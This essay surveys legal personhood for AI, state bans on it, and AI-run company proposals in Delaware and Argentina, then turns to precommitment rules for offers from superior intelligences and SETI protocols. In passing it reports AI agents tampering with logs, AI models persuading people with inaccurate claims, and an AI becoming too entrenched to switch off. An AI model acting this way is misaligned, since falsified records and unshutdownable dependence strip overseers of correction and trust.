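The restraints on corporations weakened even though corporations were no cleverer than the officials who regulated them, often because governments wanted what the companies could offer. Countries that hoped to attract a superior AI might compete as New Jersey and Delaware did, each relaxing its conditions for fear that another would get the benefits. An agreement on minimum conditions would reduce that pressure, but each country would still be tempted to break it.

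A state can also come to depend on a corporation that once depended on it. Texas kept the legal power to expel a national oil company long after that power had become too damaging to use. People who relied on an AI to run their hospitals and power stations might likewise keep the right to switch it off but be unable to bear the consequences. Standard Oil's refineries could keep working after the break-up because the people who knew how to run them stayed. If only the AI understood how the power stations worked, removing it would shut them down too.

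## Legal status for AI systems

Lawyers began arguing about legal status for AI long before any program could have used it, whereas lawmakers mostly learned what corporations would do with their rights only after granting them. No court has yet treated an AI system as a legal person. When an AI system causes damage or places an order, judges look for a human or a company to hold responsible.

### Electronic persons

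Solum's 1992 essay considered legal personhood for AI through two imaginary cases. In the first, an AI manages a trust. Critics might object that a program can't pay for its mistakes, and Solum answered that it could be insured. He took more seriously the objection that a trustee needs judgement to handle events the trust's founder didn't foresee. In the second, an AI claims constitutional rights for its own sake. Solum thought people would have good reason to accept the claim if the AI behaved in the right way and cognitive science showed that its behaviour came from processes much like those of a human mind.

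In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. The most advanced would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, arguing that Parliament had overrated what robots could do. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in 2020 Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The EU instead revised its product liability law in 2024 to cover software, including AI.

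In 2017, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known objection to legal personhood for AI systems, that it would shield their makers from liability. Chesterman gives the example of a driverless car. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing.

Governments have benefited from this kind of shield. In 1985 the International Tin Council, through which more than twenty governments had propped up the price of tin, ran out of money and left its creditors with huge losses. Britain's highest court held in 1989 that the creditors couldn't make the governments pay, because the council was a separate legal person. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, claiming in effect that the chatbot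 was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. If the chatbot had been a legal person with no money, the passenger might have got nothing.

### Would personhood be useful?

Lawmakers create legal persons either because it is useful or because they think a being matters for its own sake. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) sets out the practical case for AI personhood. When an AI agent causes harm on its own initiative, the victim may be unable to prove that any particular human was negligent. An AI that owned assets could compensate the victim. It would also have something to lose, as Salib and Goldstein argue, so a judge could deter it by threatening, for example, to bar it from buying computing time.

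The difficulty of proving negligence is a weak reason for personhood, because a legislature can make the developer or operator pay without proof of fault. Chesterman prefers this kind of solution, together with traceable code and a requirement to set money aside for potential harms. The deterrence argument is stronger, but it matters mainly for systems whose owners can't reliably correct them.

*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents an economic argument by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank that AI persons would make poor defendants. A New York taxi owner divided his cabs among ten companies, and because AI persons cost almost nothing to create, an owner could divide assets among many more of them. If a company with $1 million made each of its 100 delivery robots a separate legal person with $10,000, someone injured by a robot could recover only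 $10,000 instead of up to $1 million.

Zucca also points out that many AI persons would run on the same model, so one defect could make them all fail together. Suppose 1,000 of them each have an independent 1% chance of causing $100,000 of damage in a year. Together they will cause about $1 million of damage, and a shared fund of $2 million will nearly always cover it. If they instead share a model with a 1% chance of a defect that affects every copy, most years will cost nothing, but a bad year will cost $100 million. Only the model's developer can do much to prevent such a defect, and Zucca finds that developers now bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

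*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) goes further, arguing that almost any right granted to AI would start a slide towards human disempowerment. The history of corporations gives this some support, since courts eventually extended property owners' protections to election spending. But corporations still can't vote, which shows that such a slide can stop. AI Frontiers points out that votes for AI would be especially dangerous because a company could copy one system into millions of voters.

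### Would an AI deserve it?

Chesterman thinks an AI's claim to legal status based on moral worth would require sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability, and he finds no evidence of consciousness in any present system. An AI's ability to talk like a person doesn't persuade him that it is conscious. The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, and passing it doesn't show that the machine experiences anything.

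Hoel and Aguirre likewise doubt that current neural networks are conscious, because of how engineers build them. They add that any consciousness these systems had would be of the wrong kind, because a leading AI system is more like a swarm than like a person, who is a single subject lasting through time. This is a good argument against giving such a system the rights of one human being, but it doesn't rule out wronging the system, because a swarm might still suffer.

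Researchers disagree about how likely AI systems are to develop some form of inner experience. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance of this within a decade. If it happened, a parliament could protect AI systems from abuse without making them legal persons, as it does with animals.

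### Chesterman's case for waiting

Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, since some have already granted it to Indian temples and a New Zealand river. They would be obliged to do so only if an AI had a moral claim to it, and he thinks none has. He argues that all legal systems should refrain for now, because the companies that make and use AI could avoid responsibility by shifting it to the new legal persons.

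He doesn't want to rule out personhood for good. One arrangement he considers would let AI systems act as agents in limited fields such as trading or logistics, on behalf of humans and never in their own name. An international charter could also stop one country from granting a status that others refuse to accept.

Chesterman suggests that humans may one day have to ask whether a superintelligence will recognise them, instead of deciding whether to recognise it. A superintelligence that made the rules could use the same two grounds, giving humans legal standing because they are useful or because they deserve it for their own sake. Humans would be safer with the second, since they would keep the first only while they stayed useful. But humans who had denied a conscious AI standing for its own sake would be in an awkward position to argue for theirs. Granting AI personhood early would still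 not guarantee the same treatment later, because a superintelligence need not follow human precedent.

### Other ways to divide the question

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) focuses more on whether the law will remain coherent than on liability. It accepts that judges can handle today's systems by treating them as objects. But people may want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, none of which is legally possible with an object.

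Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. A fictional person, such as a company, exists because the law constitutes it, whereas a human being exists anyway and the law only recognises her. International bodies call this recognition "legal identity", and it normally brings rights to life, due process and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour legal identity for some advanced future systems. That would be a far larger step than granting company-style rights. An AI with a right to life could object to being switched off, and officials would have to decide whether each new copy was a new person.

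Other scholars think legal status can be granted in parts. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, contrasts the standard definition of a legal person with the bundle theory, in which personhood is a cluster of separate elements such as owning property or being liable for harm. The legal scholar Claudio Novelli and colleagues also describe legal personality as bundles of rights and duties. On this view, an AI could hold insurance and answer lawsuits without having a right to vote or to go on existing. This approach fits Orts's distinction between people, who are human beings, and persons, a legal category that also covers organisations. A legislature could therefore call something a person without giving it the same standing as human beings.

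Partial status would let lawmakers grant AI systems some rights and protections without granting all of them, but they would still have to explain why they were granting each one. If they gave AI systems a right to own property for the convenience of creditors, they could withdraw it when it stopped being convenient, but they couldn't withdraw a protection against suffering for that reason.

In 2019 the law professor John Linarelli wrote about AGI and contract law. Ordinary software is not a party to the deals it makes, because the law attributes them to whoever uses it. But judges may struggle to decide what the user knew. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore exchange Quoine led a trader's program to sell the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine cancelled the trades. Singapore's highest court held in 2020 that Quoine had no right to cancel them. The judges examined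 what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the software to decide whether the trader knew of any mistake.

Judging a program's agreement by the state of mind of the person behind it works if the program only follows its author's instructions. An AGI might agree to terms that its owner never imagined, so the owner's state of mind would reveal little about the bargain. Courts usually judge agreement by outward words and conduct, and an AGI could satisfy that test without being conscious. To be a party in its own right, it would also need the legal capacity to hold rights and duties and, in practice, something to pay with.

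### Bans and court rulings

According to AI Frontiers, legislators in 12 American states had introduced bills to exclude AI from personhood by September 2026, and four states had enacted them.

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements or inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Gives a general definition of "person" |
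| Utah | 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, animals and parts of nature |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in state law |

AI Frontiers counts all four as bans, but Liebman shows that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill before passing it. FastDemocracy records that the Tennessee law took effect as a public chapter in April 2026. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the law's sponsors pointed to robot chief executives, chatbots that ran for office and deaths linked to AI companions.

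Some newer bills also deny that AI can have a mind. Ohio's House Bill 469 would rule out treating any AI system as conscious or self-aware. Missouri's *HB 1746* would classify AI systems as "non-sentient entities" for all purposes of state law and bar them from marrying. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the state was not among the four with a law by September. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has requested a bill for 2027 to stop criminals from blaming their AI, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

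*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found near-identical wording in many of the bills and virtually no organised opposition. It argues that the bills are unlikely to do much about the harms that worry their sponsors. Denying personhood to a chatbot doesn't stop a child from becoming attached to it. Denying personhood does prevent a company from shifting legal blame onto its software, but it doesn't settle which of several companies should pay.

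The Regulatory Review objects that these laws close the question permanently, because none has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. It suggests requiring a new vote after ten years, or whenever a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. The objection is overstated, since a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. Refusing personhood for now is also easier to reverse than granting it, because an AI with property and contracts would have customers and creditors who relied on its status. The clauses about consciousness are harder to defend, because a legislature can decide who may own a house, but its vote doesn't change whether a system is conscious.

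Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents that named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023, both holding that an inventor must be a human being. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court overturned the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent in 2021 without examining whether a machine could be an inventor. In 2025 another US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. These judges were interpreting patent and copyright statutes, and they left open whether a legislature could make an AI a legal person.

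The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia, but Chesterman dismisses this as a publicity stunt.

### Companies run by AI

The bans leave open whether an AI may run a company, which is already a legal person. In the mid-2010s the law professor Shawn Bayern described how an AI might do this under existing American law. A human sets up a limited liability company and writes into its operating agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. The human then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property and sign contracts, so the program can do both through it. Many states wind up a company that has no members, but a founder might avoid this by making two companies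 own each other. Courts might reject such an arrangement, since legislators wrote these statutes for businesses with people behind them.

Delaware may soon make such tricks unnecessary. In July 2026 its secretary of state and the head of Norm AI, a firm that encodes law into AI systems, announced a plan for an "Artificial Intelligence Company". Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes a draft law under which an AI agent would manage the company, with no need for directors or employees. A human or another company would own it and supply its capital, and would not be liable for its debts except in cases such as fraud or a failure to keep it adequately funded. The agent would check each action against built-in limits and keep a log. The company could not engage in banking, and a committee of officials would decide who could take part. The law would expire after 36 months unless legislators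 extended it.

Supporters say that AI-run business is coming anyway and that regulators need to observe it under controlled conditions. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes David Hoffman, a law professor, who called the plan "a solution in search of a problem". Fasken lists practical doubts. Nobody knows who would pay if the damage exceeded the company's capital, or what would happen to its contracts if officials shut it down. AI agents have also tampered with logs in recent incidents, so the log might be unreliable when investigators need it.

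Delaware's motives deserve some suspicion too. Company fees and taxes bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Texas and Nevada are luring companies away. The secretary of state has indicated that income from AI companies is part of the reason for the plan. In October James Comer, chair of the U.S. House oversight committee, demanded documents about the plan, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. The state legislature is due to return in January 2027.

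Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a similar bill in June 2026. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that corporate lawyers said the original text required a human administrator, but iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires read it as allowing boards made up of AI agents. In August, the government's leader in the Senate said her side would amend the bill to require responsible humans. The bill was still before the Senate when iProfesional described it.

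In both plans the company is the legal person and the AI only runs it. Hoel and Aguirre reply that this gives the AI a corporation's rights in practice. They are largely right about everyday business, since the AI would decide what to buy and whom to sue. But the state could still dissolve the company, and its owner would have money at stake.

### An intelligence that no state created

An extraterrestrial intelligence fits badly into all these categories. Idaho's law would arguably exclude both a living visitor and a machine from personhood, because the first might count as a nonhuman animal and the second as artificial intelligence. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri would also deny personhood to "astronomical objects", a term presumably meant to cover planets and not their inhabitants. None of this would bind the US federal government, which conducts foreign relations and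 whose treaties override state law.

Alexander and colleagues draw a more helpful distinction between what humans can create in law and what they can only recognise. Delaware can create and dissolve a company, but an extraterrestrial civilisation would exist before any human law recognised it, and would go on existing even if every parliament denied it. For a single visitor, humans might adapt legal identity, which the United Nations already allows an official authority to confer on someone whose birth was never registered.

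A whole civilisation would be more like a foreign state. Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state needs a permanent population, a territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states, and its political existence doesn't depend on other states recognising it. But foreign states, unlike companies, are immune from many lawsuits in other countries' courts, so treating a far stronger party as a state would protect it from many lawsuits by people it harmed.

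Governments could recognise a narrower legal status. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations, though not a state, was an international person with only the rights and duties its purposes required. Humans could similarly accept that a non-human civilisation can make agreements without granting it immunity.

Governments could not make a distant civilisation register, but they could regulate whoever acts for it on Earth. Many already require a foreign company to name a local agent who can receive court papers. In the reactor offer, a body of human trustees could hold the designs, keep a fund to compensate anyone the program harmed, and have the power to stop the program. Victims would then have someone to sue, though the fund might be far too small.

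Humans could bind themselves even if the giver had no legal status. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although no other state had promised anything in return. Governments could make a similar public commitment to run the program. If they broke it, the giver could sue in a human court only if the court first accepted that the giver was able to sue.

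## Deciding before contact

A government that promises to run the giver's program does so after seeing the offer, but governments could also commit themselves before anyone has offered anything. Such a precommitment is more binding than a plan, which people can drop without penalty. For example, someone who plans not to drive home from a party can precommit by giving a friend her car keys beforehand.

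In 1991 Italy passed a law to freeze the assets of kidnap victims' families, to stop them from paying ransoms. Kidnappings had been falling for years and kept falling, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed. Any precommitment that works will sometimes hurt the people it binds, and this law was hard on the families, who lost the power to pay just when they most wanted to.

### Time, judgement and deterrence

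States are slow to agree. Negotiators worked on the UN's law of the sea convention from 1973 to 1982, and it took effect in 1994. Even the astronomers' latest declaration on SETI, a four-page, non-binding document, took about four years to revise. Contact could leave much less time. In *Will First Contact With ET Spark a War Among Humans?*, Axe (2022) quotes the philosopher Chelsea Haramia, who expects events to "move very quickly" after contact and thinks people should reason through what they can now.

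If an offer came by radio from 1,000 light years away, the pressure to decide quickly would come from other humans, not from the sender, who would hardly notice a delay of a few decades. Anyone with a powerful transmitter could reply to the offer, and anyone with a large enough computer could run any program it contained, so the most impatient group would set the pace. An offer from an AI might leave only hours to decide if the company that owned the system was free to accept.

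People would also have to judge the offer while somebody was trying to persuade them, and AI models can already change people's minds with inaccurate claims. A rule made beforehand avoids that pressure, but people who decide in advance can be wrong about what they will want. Healthy people, for example, often expect life with a serious disability to be worse than disabled people report. People may also have preconceptions about contact. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, quote the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, who warns that popular culture has depicted contact so often that its images will strongly influence how people react.

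A known rule might also improve the offers that people receive. Suppose an agreement would create a gain of 100, and the stronger party proposes a split that people can only accept or refuse. People who judge the proposal when it arrives do better by accepting 1 than by getting nothing, so a selfish party will offer them 1. If the party knows that people have committed to refusing anything below 30, it does better by offering 30 and keeping 70. But if it could gain 80 by dealing with somebody else, it would leave, and people would get nothing instead of 1.

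A rule can deter an offer only if the other side learns of the rule before making the offer. A message that arrives tomorrow from 1,000 light years away was sent a thousand years ago, so no rule made now could have influenced it. Deterrence makes more sense against a probe that has been listening nearby, or an AI that has read the rule during its training.

### Choosing terms before anyone knows who will gain

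Neighbours can agree to share the cost of a house fire only while none of them knows whose house will burn. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. If AI began to improve AI very quickly, one country might gain a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources (a "decisive strategic advantage"). Before they know which of them will win, both might prefer to agree to share those resources.

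In Forethought's example, the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. A government values each tenfold increase equally, so *r* units are worth log₁₀(*r*). Winning is worth 4 and losing 0. A country with probability *p* of winning has an expected value of 4*p*, the same as a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units. At even odds that is 100 units, so both countries should much prefer a guaranteed 5,000.

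The total gain from sharing is whatever remains of the 10,000 units once each country has received enough to match its prospects in the race:

10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

| Leading country's chance of winning | Gain from sharing, as a share of all resources | Smallest share the leading country would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 1% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 95% | 37% | 63% |
| 99% | 9% | 91% |

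The gain shrinks as the countries learn who is likely to win. If new evidence moves the odds from even to 90% for either side, the gain falls from 98% to 60%. Waiting reduces the gain on average even when one country is already ahead, because widening the lead reduces the gain more than narrowing it by the same amount increases it. An equal split remains acceptable to both countries as long as neither's chance of winning exceeds about 92%.

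These results depend on both governments disliking risk and agreeing about the odds. A government that didn't mind risk would value an even chance of 10,000 units at about 5,000, so it would gain nothing from an equal split. If each government believed it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy both. Rivals are often overconfident in this way, which is one reason they go to war.

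The country that won would also be tempted to break the agreement. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow in step and retaliate against small breaches, jointly build an enforcer controlled by AI, or each install AI systems that would damage their own side if it cheated. Each method fails if one country can secretly become strong enough to win. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that stronger parties have often broken earlier deals, as Māori found after signing the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840.

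The same reasoning supports an early agreement about offers from a superior intelligence. Today no country knows whose telescope will pick up a message, so most would gain from a rule that whoever receives useful designs must share them. A country that already had the designs would have a reason to reject that rule. There is less uncertainty with AI, because a few countries already host nearly all the leading developers, and those countries would probably want better terms. Not knowing who will benefit also makes people fairer only to one another, since an extraterrestrial civilisation that knew it was far stronger would have no such reason to accept equal terms.

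Forethought's main worry is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought therefore considers several safeguards:

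- Only people who can show that they understand a deal may enter it.
- An impartial body can cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time.
- Nobody may commit more than a fixed part, such as 10%, of their eventual claim on future resources.
- Society can restrict how the winners use what they gain, for example by forbidding weapons.

A cap seems the most dependable of these, because it limits the damage even if nobody notices the mistake. In the reactor offer, people could allow the program to run on only a small share of the world's computers, though a cap would fail if the program could spread. The power to cancel needs a trustworthy judge. Forethought suggests that a future AI model could decide, but that would be unwise if the deal was with an AI, since the judge might share that AI's aims.

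An agreement can also cover a limited period, such as 20 years. Forethought notes that the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. But if one side has become much stronger by the time an agreement ends, it can dictate the new terms, and both sides may race to gain strength as that date approaches.

### Objections to early rules

Everything people know about intelligent life comes from one planet, which is partly why Bohlander thinks metalaw is premature. Wright and colleagues quote the space lawyer Vladimír Kopal, who warned in 1990 that legislation should wait until contact was an established fact. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to write detailed rules about what extraterrestrials need or what would offend them, but a much weaker reason to delay rules about human conduct, such as who calls a meeting and what tests a program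 must pass before anyone runs it. Similarly, in Axe's *We Need a Diplomatic Game Plan for When We Meet E.T.*, Haramia accepts that the right decision will depend on facts nobody yet has, but thinks this shouldn't stop people from preparing for what they can foresee.

Early rules may also be wrong, so people need a way to change them, but a rule they can change at will doesn't bind them. One compromise is to make amendments easy to pass but delay their effect by a year. People could then correct errors during the long wait before contact, but couldn't drop a rule as soon as a tempting offer arrived. The delay could be disastrous if the offer included a cure for a spreading disease. An exception for emergencies would help, but it would also give a dishonest party a reason to create an emergency.

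Governments may ignore the rules. The geophysicist Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan, a scholar of religion, argued in 2020 that states pursue their own interests when they think something vital is at stake. In an extract printed in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (Wisian 2020), they expect such states not to care about a scientists' protocol. Rules work better when other countries can see a breach and respond to it. For example, members of the Antarctic Treaty may inspect one another's stations at any time. Governments could also use physical safeguards, such as computers that run an outside program only after officials from several countries have entered their codes.

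A stronger party could read a published rule and design an offer that gets around it. If the rule banned agreements lasting more than 50 years, the party could propose a 49-year agreement whose effects nobody could undo. Keeping the rule secret is a poor solution, because a secret rule deters nobody and a capable AI might discover it anyway. Cipher designers face a similar problem, and since 1883 they have tried to follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

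Some rules about offers come closer to this standard than others. A 50-year limit is easy to evade, but a requirement that people be able to stop the program at any time is harder to get around. The giver could still make stopping very painful, perhaps by designing reactors that work only while the program runs. A good rule would therefore also require people to test, before accepting, whether they could manage after stopping.

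### The astronomers' declarations

The existing rules come mostly from astronomers, who at first worried more about false alarms than about offers. Radar and other human signals had misled searchers by 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud*, and premature claims could have embarrassed the field. The first agreed text was the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989). Under it, a discoverer would check the evidence, tell the other parties to the declaration and the relevant national authorities, and then inform astronomers everywhere and the UN. Like the 2026 declaration, it barred replies before international consultations but left the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement.

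In its *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995), the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics proposed that the UN's committee on outer space hold consultations open to all interested states and seek a consensus. The General Assembly would then consider deciding whether to send a message and what to put in it. Any message would speak for all humankind, and the public would see the text before anyone transmitted it. States were not to help anyone who broke these principles. The draft also recommended considering a lasting institution, because an exchange of messages could take many years.

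This was the most ambitious of the astronomers' texts because it was addressed to states and covered all messages, including those sent before any detection. The academy presented it to the UN's outer space committee in 2000, but it remained a draft.

In 2010 the academy replaced the 1989 declaration with a shorter one, which the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection* reproduces. Its signatories promised not to reply without first seeking the "guidance and consent" of a broadly representative body such as the UN. The promise requires them only to seek consent, not to get it, but the word "consent" suggests that the UN could refuse.

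The academy began another revision in 2022. Garrett and colleagues, who led it, report that the clause on replies was still in dispute in 2025. Their October 2024 draft had used stronger wording than the 2010 text, and the next draft offered a milder alternative. The academy said in the press release announcing the final version (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026) that the process had involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. Garrett and colleagues had invited more than 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and received 30 responses. Members of the academy's SETI committee still approved the text by a very large majority in a vote that ended in January 2026, according to *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026).

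The declaration of June 2026 has eight principles.

| Principle | What it asks of SETI researchers and their institutions |
|---|---|
| 1. Candidate evidence | Check it, ideally at several facilities with different instruments and methods |
| 2. Sharing information | Answer reasonable questions honestly, label speculation and correct false alarms; no duty to disclose checks before confirmation |
| 3. Confirmed detection | Promptly tell the public, scientists and the UN Secretary-General, and publish a peer-reviewed report that includes any information content |
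| 4. Monitoring and archives | Keep observing, and store the data in at least two places in different regions |
| 5. Protecting the evidence | Keep tamper-proof records and seek international protection for the radio frequencies involved |
| 6. Standing advisers | Maintain a sub-committee with experts in science, ethics, law, social science and communication |
| 7. Replies | Send none until consultations through the UN and other broadly representative bodies have reached an outcome |
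| 8. Ethics and law | Act honestly, obey the law and work with ethicists and legal authorities |

The first five principles are sound advice for confirming that a signal is real. Independent checks would guard against error and fraud, and secure records would make it harder to alter a message later. The sixth principle is more useful for judging an offer, because the advisers would include ethicists and lawyers. In June the academy had not yet set up the permanent sub-committee, which will only advise.

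### What the 2026 declaration leaves undecided

The new declaration is in one respect a weaker precommitment than the 2010 text it replaced, because nobody has personally promised to follow it. The 2010 text had signatories, who made a promise in their own names. Garrett and colleagues decided that institutions and individuals shouldn't sign the new version, because they wanted the whole SETI community to share responsibility for it. This avoids the impression that only signatories need to behave well.

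The declaration does not bind states either, and compliance is voluntary even for scientists. The physicist Paul Davies conceded in Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2010) that nothing could stop an astronomer from taking a discovery straight to the press or a government. He still thought SETI researchers would probably make the discovery and follow the procedure.

A footnote excludes messages that people send before any detection. This exclusion is convenient for the academy, since astronomers disagree strongly about such messages, but it leaves an odd gap. A group could beam an invitation to a nearby star today without breaking the declaration, but it would have to consult others before answering a message from that star.

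There is still no procedure for consulting, 37 years after the academy first left it to a separate agreement. If a signal arrived tomorrow, nobody would know who should call the meeting, how long it could last or what would count as a decision. Governments could disagree about whether the consultations had ended or hardly begun.

The ban on replies might not apply to the reactor offer, because people could accept it by building the reactors and running the program without replying. An astronomer who followed all eight principles would publish the designs and the program, and anybody could then run it. Rules that cover only messages are therefore too narrow for this kind of offer.

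### Would states fight over contact?

Wisian and Traphagan think that the greatest danger after a detection may come from other humans. Scientific knowledge that seemed trivial to an advanced civilisation might allow one country to dominate the world. Wisian argues that sending and receiving interstellar messages requires large, specialised facilities, and supposes for the sake of argument that there are a dozen, far fewer than the sites US-led forces targeted in Iraq. A superpower might therefore hope to keep its own link to the extraterrestrials while cutting everyone else's, which could lead to a world war over information. Wisian and Traphagan recommend that radio telescopes adopt security measures like those at nuclear power plants.

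Wright and colleagues answer that a monopoly would be very hard to keep. Astronomers need large, versatile telescopes to search because they don't know where a signal will come from or at what frequency. Once they find one, a much simpler receiver is usually enough. Wright and colleagues estimate that it would cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars, and point out that engineers could adapt the many dishes that now communicate with satellites. A reply from even the nearest star would take at least eight years, which would give rivals time to build their own equipment.

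They also doubt that alien science would quickly make a country powerful. Medieval scholars given a textbook on nuclear weapons could not have built a bomb, because they lacked the physics and the industry. A country advanced enough to use a new idea would probably have rivals close behind it. A government might also gain more prestige from announcing the discovery than from hiding it.

Wright and colleagues make the stronger argument about receivers. Axe reports Wisian's reply that a faint signal would still require a major telescope, which takes a long time to build. That could give a rich country a temporary monopoly, but only if the signal was too weak for all but the largest telescopes.

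The example of the medieval scholars is less convincing when applied to an offer. A textbook written for modern engineers would have baffled them, but a party that wanted humans to accept its reactor would presumably design one that humans could build. Wright and colleagues allow for such exceptions and mention fusion and advanced AI. They add that rivals including the United States and China have agreed to share the results of ITER, an international fusion project. But scientists there are still developing the technology, and a country that already had a working reactor might be less willing to share it.

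The Covid-19 pandemic offers some evidence about how states behave under this kind of pressure. *What Can SETI Scholars Learn from the Covid-19 Pandemic?* (Traphagan 2020) proposes it as a case study for contact. Wright and colleagues cite governments that gave away vaccines and equipment to win influence. But in early 2020, dozens of governments restricted exports of masks and other medical supplies. States may well keep what they urgently need and share what they can spare.

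The two sides agree that a false belief in a monopoly could start a conflict. Wright and colleagues argue that guarding telescopes like nuclear plants would make this more likely, because outsiders would suspect a discovery. They recommend that observatories publish their raw data as soon as possible, so that any gap would alert other astronomers. Wisian wants telescopes that several countries run together, with data links that no member can interrupt. According to Axe, both sides think scientists should share what they find.

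Sharing a signal openly makes war over it less likely, but it also makes a dangerous offer harder to refuse. If every country receives the program, no single body can hold it back while people decide whether to run it. Secrecy would not solve this for long, since other observers could pick up the same signal. Governments would have to control the large computers that could run the program, which is a job for regulators rather than astronomers.

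A monopoly would be much easier to keep over an AI than over a radio signal from space, because the company that builds the AI decides who may use it, and rivals can't listen in with a cheap dish. Governments that wanted to prevent a race over an AI's offer would need to require companies to report such offers and have inspectors who could check whether they were complying.

### The draft treaty on relations with extraterrestrials

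John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute, has tried to turn the astronomers' voluntary principles into law. In *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (Gertz, 2016), he called for regulating both messages to the stars and what people do after a detection. In *Interstellar Diplomacy* (Gertz, 2023), he warns that nations have not planned for the aftermath of a first detection. He thinks that detection might involve an artificially intelligent probe already in the solar system, which would allow a conversation without delays of centuries.

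His proposed treaty would govern how states deal with extraterrestrial intelligence, whether robotic or biological. Under its main terms, as Axe describes them, every member state could search for extraterrestrials, but only for the benefit of all humankind. Whoever made contact would have to tell the UN immediately. If the extraterrestrials seemed hostile, the UN could shut down communication with their home world. If they seemed friendly, their probe or institution would have the legal rights of a human ambassador. A UN committee would examine each message before the General Assembly voted on it.

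This proposal would fill several gaps in the 2026 declaration, because it would bind the states that joined and name a body to decide. Its main weakness is that it depends so heavily on whether the visitors seem friendly. Visitors who wanted to deceive people would take care to seem friendly, and would gain the rights of an ambassador by doing so. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention, the host country may not arrest an ambassador or search the embassy without permission. If a probe had the same protection, people could not open it to examine the program it carried. They could expel it, as a country can expel a diplomat, but only if it was willing to go or they were able to remove it. An unknown visitor should instead have a narrower status that grants safe passage but requires it to accept inspection.

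As Axe describes it, the treaty controls what humans say to the other side. It would need another clause to stop a member state from accepting an offer without replying, by running a program or building a machine.

Experts who spoke to Axe supported the idea of a treaty but disagreed about its prospects. Traphagan wants every country to help write it, so that Western powers don't dominate. Wisian doubts that governments would agree to it. Gertz replies that most of the world took decades to agree to act on climate change, and that a treaty on extraterrestrials could take as long or longer. Haramia thinks the attempt would be worthwhile anyway, because negotiators would have to think of humanity as one species.

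*On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* considers a nonbinding UN resolution or declaration of principles as an alternative to a treaty. Governments could adopt one faster, and could begin with the consultation procedure that astronomers have been waiting for since 1989. The resolution could name the official who calls the meeting, set a minimum time for studying an offer, and ask states to keep outside programs off their large computers until the study is finished.
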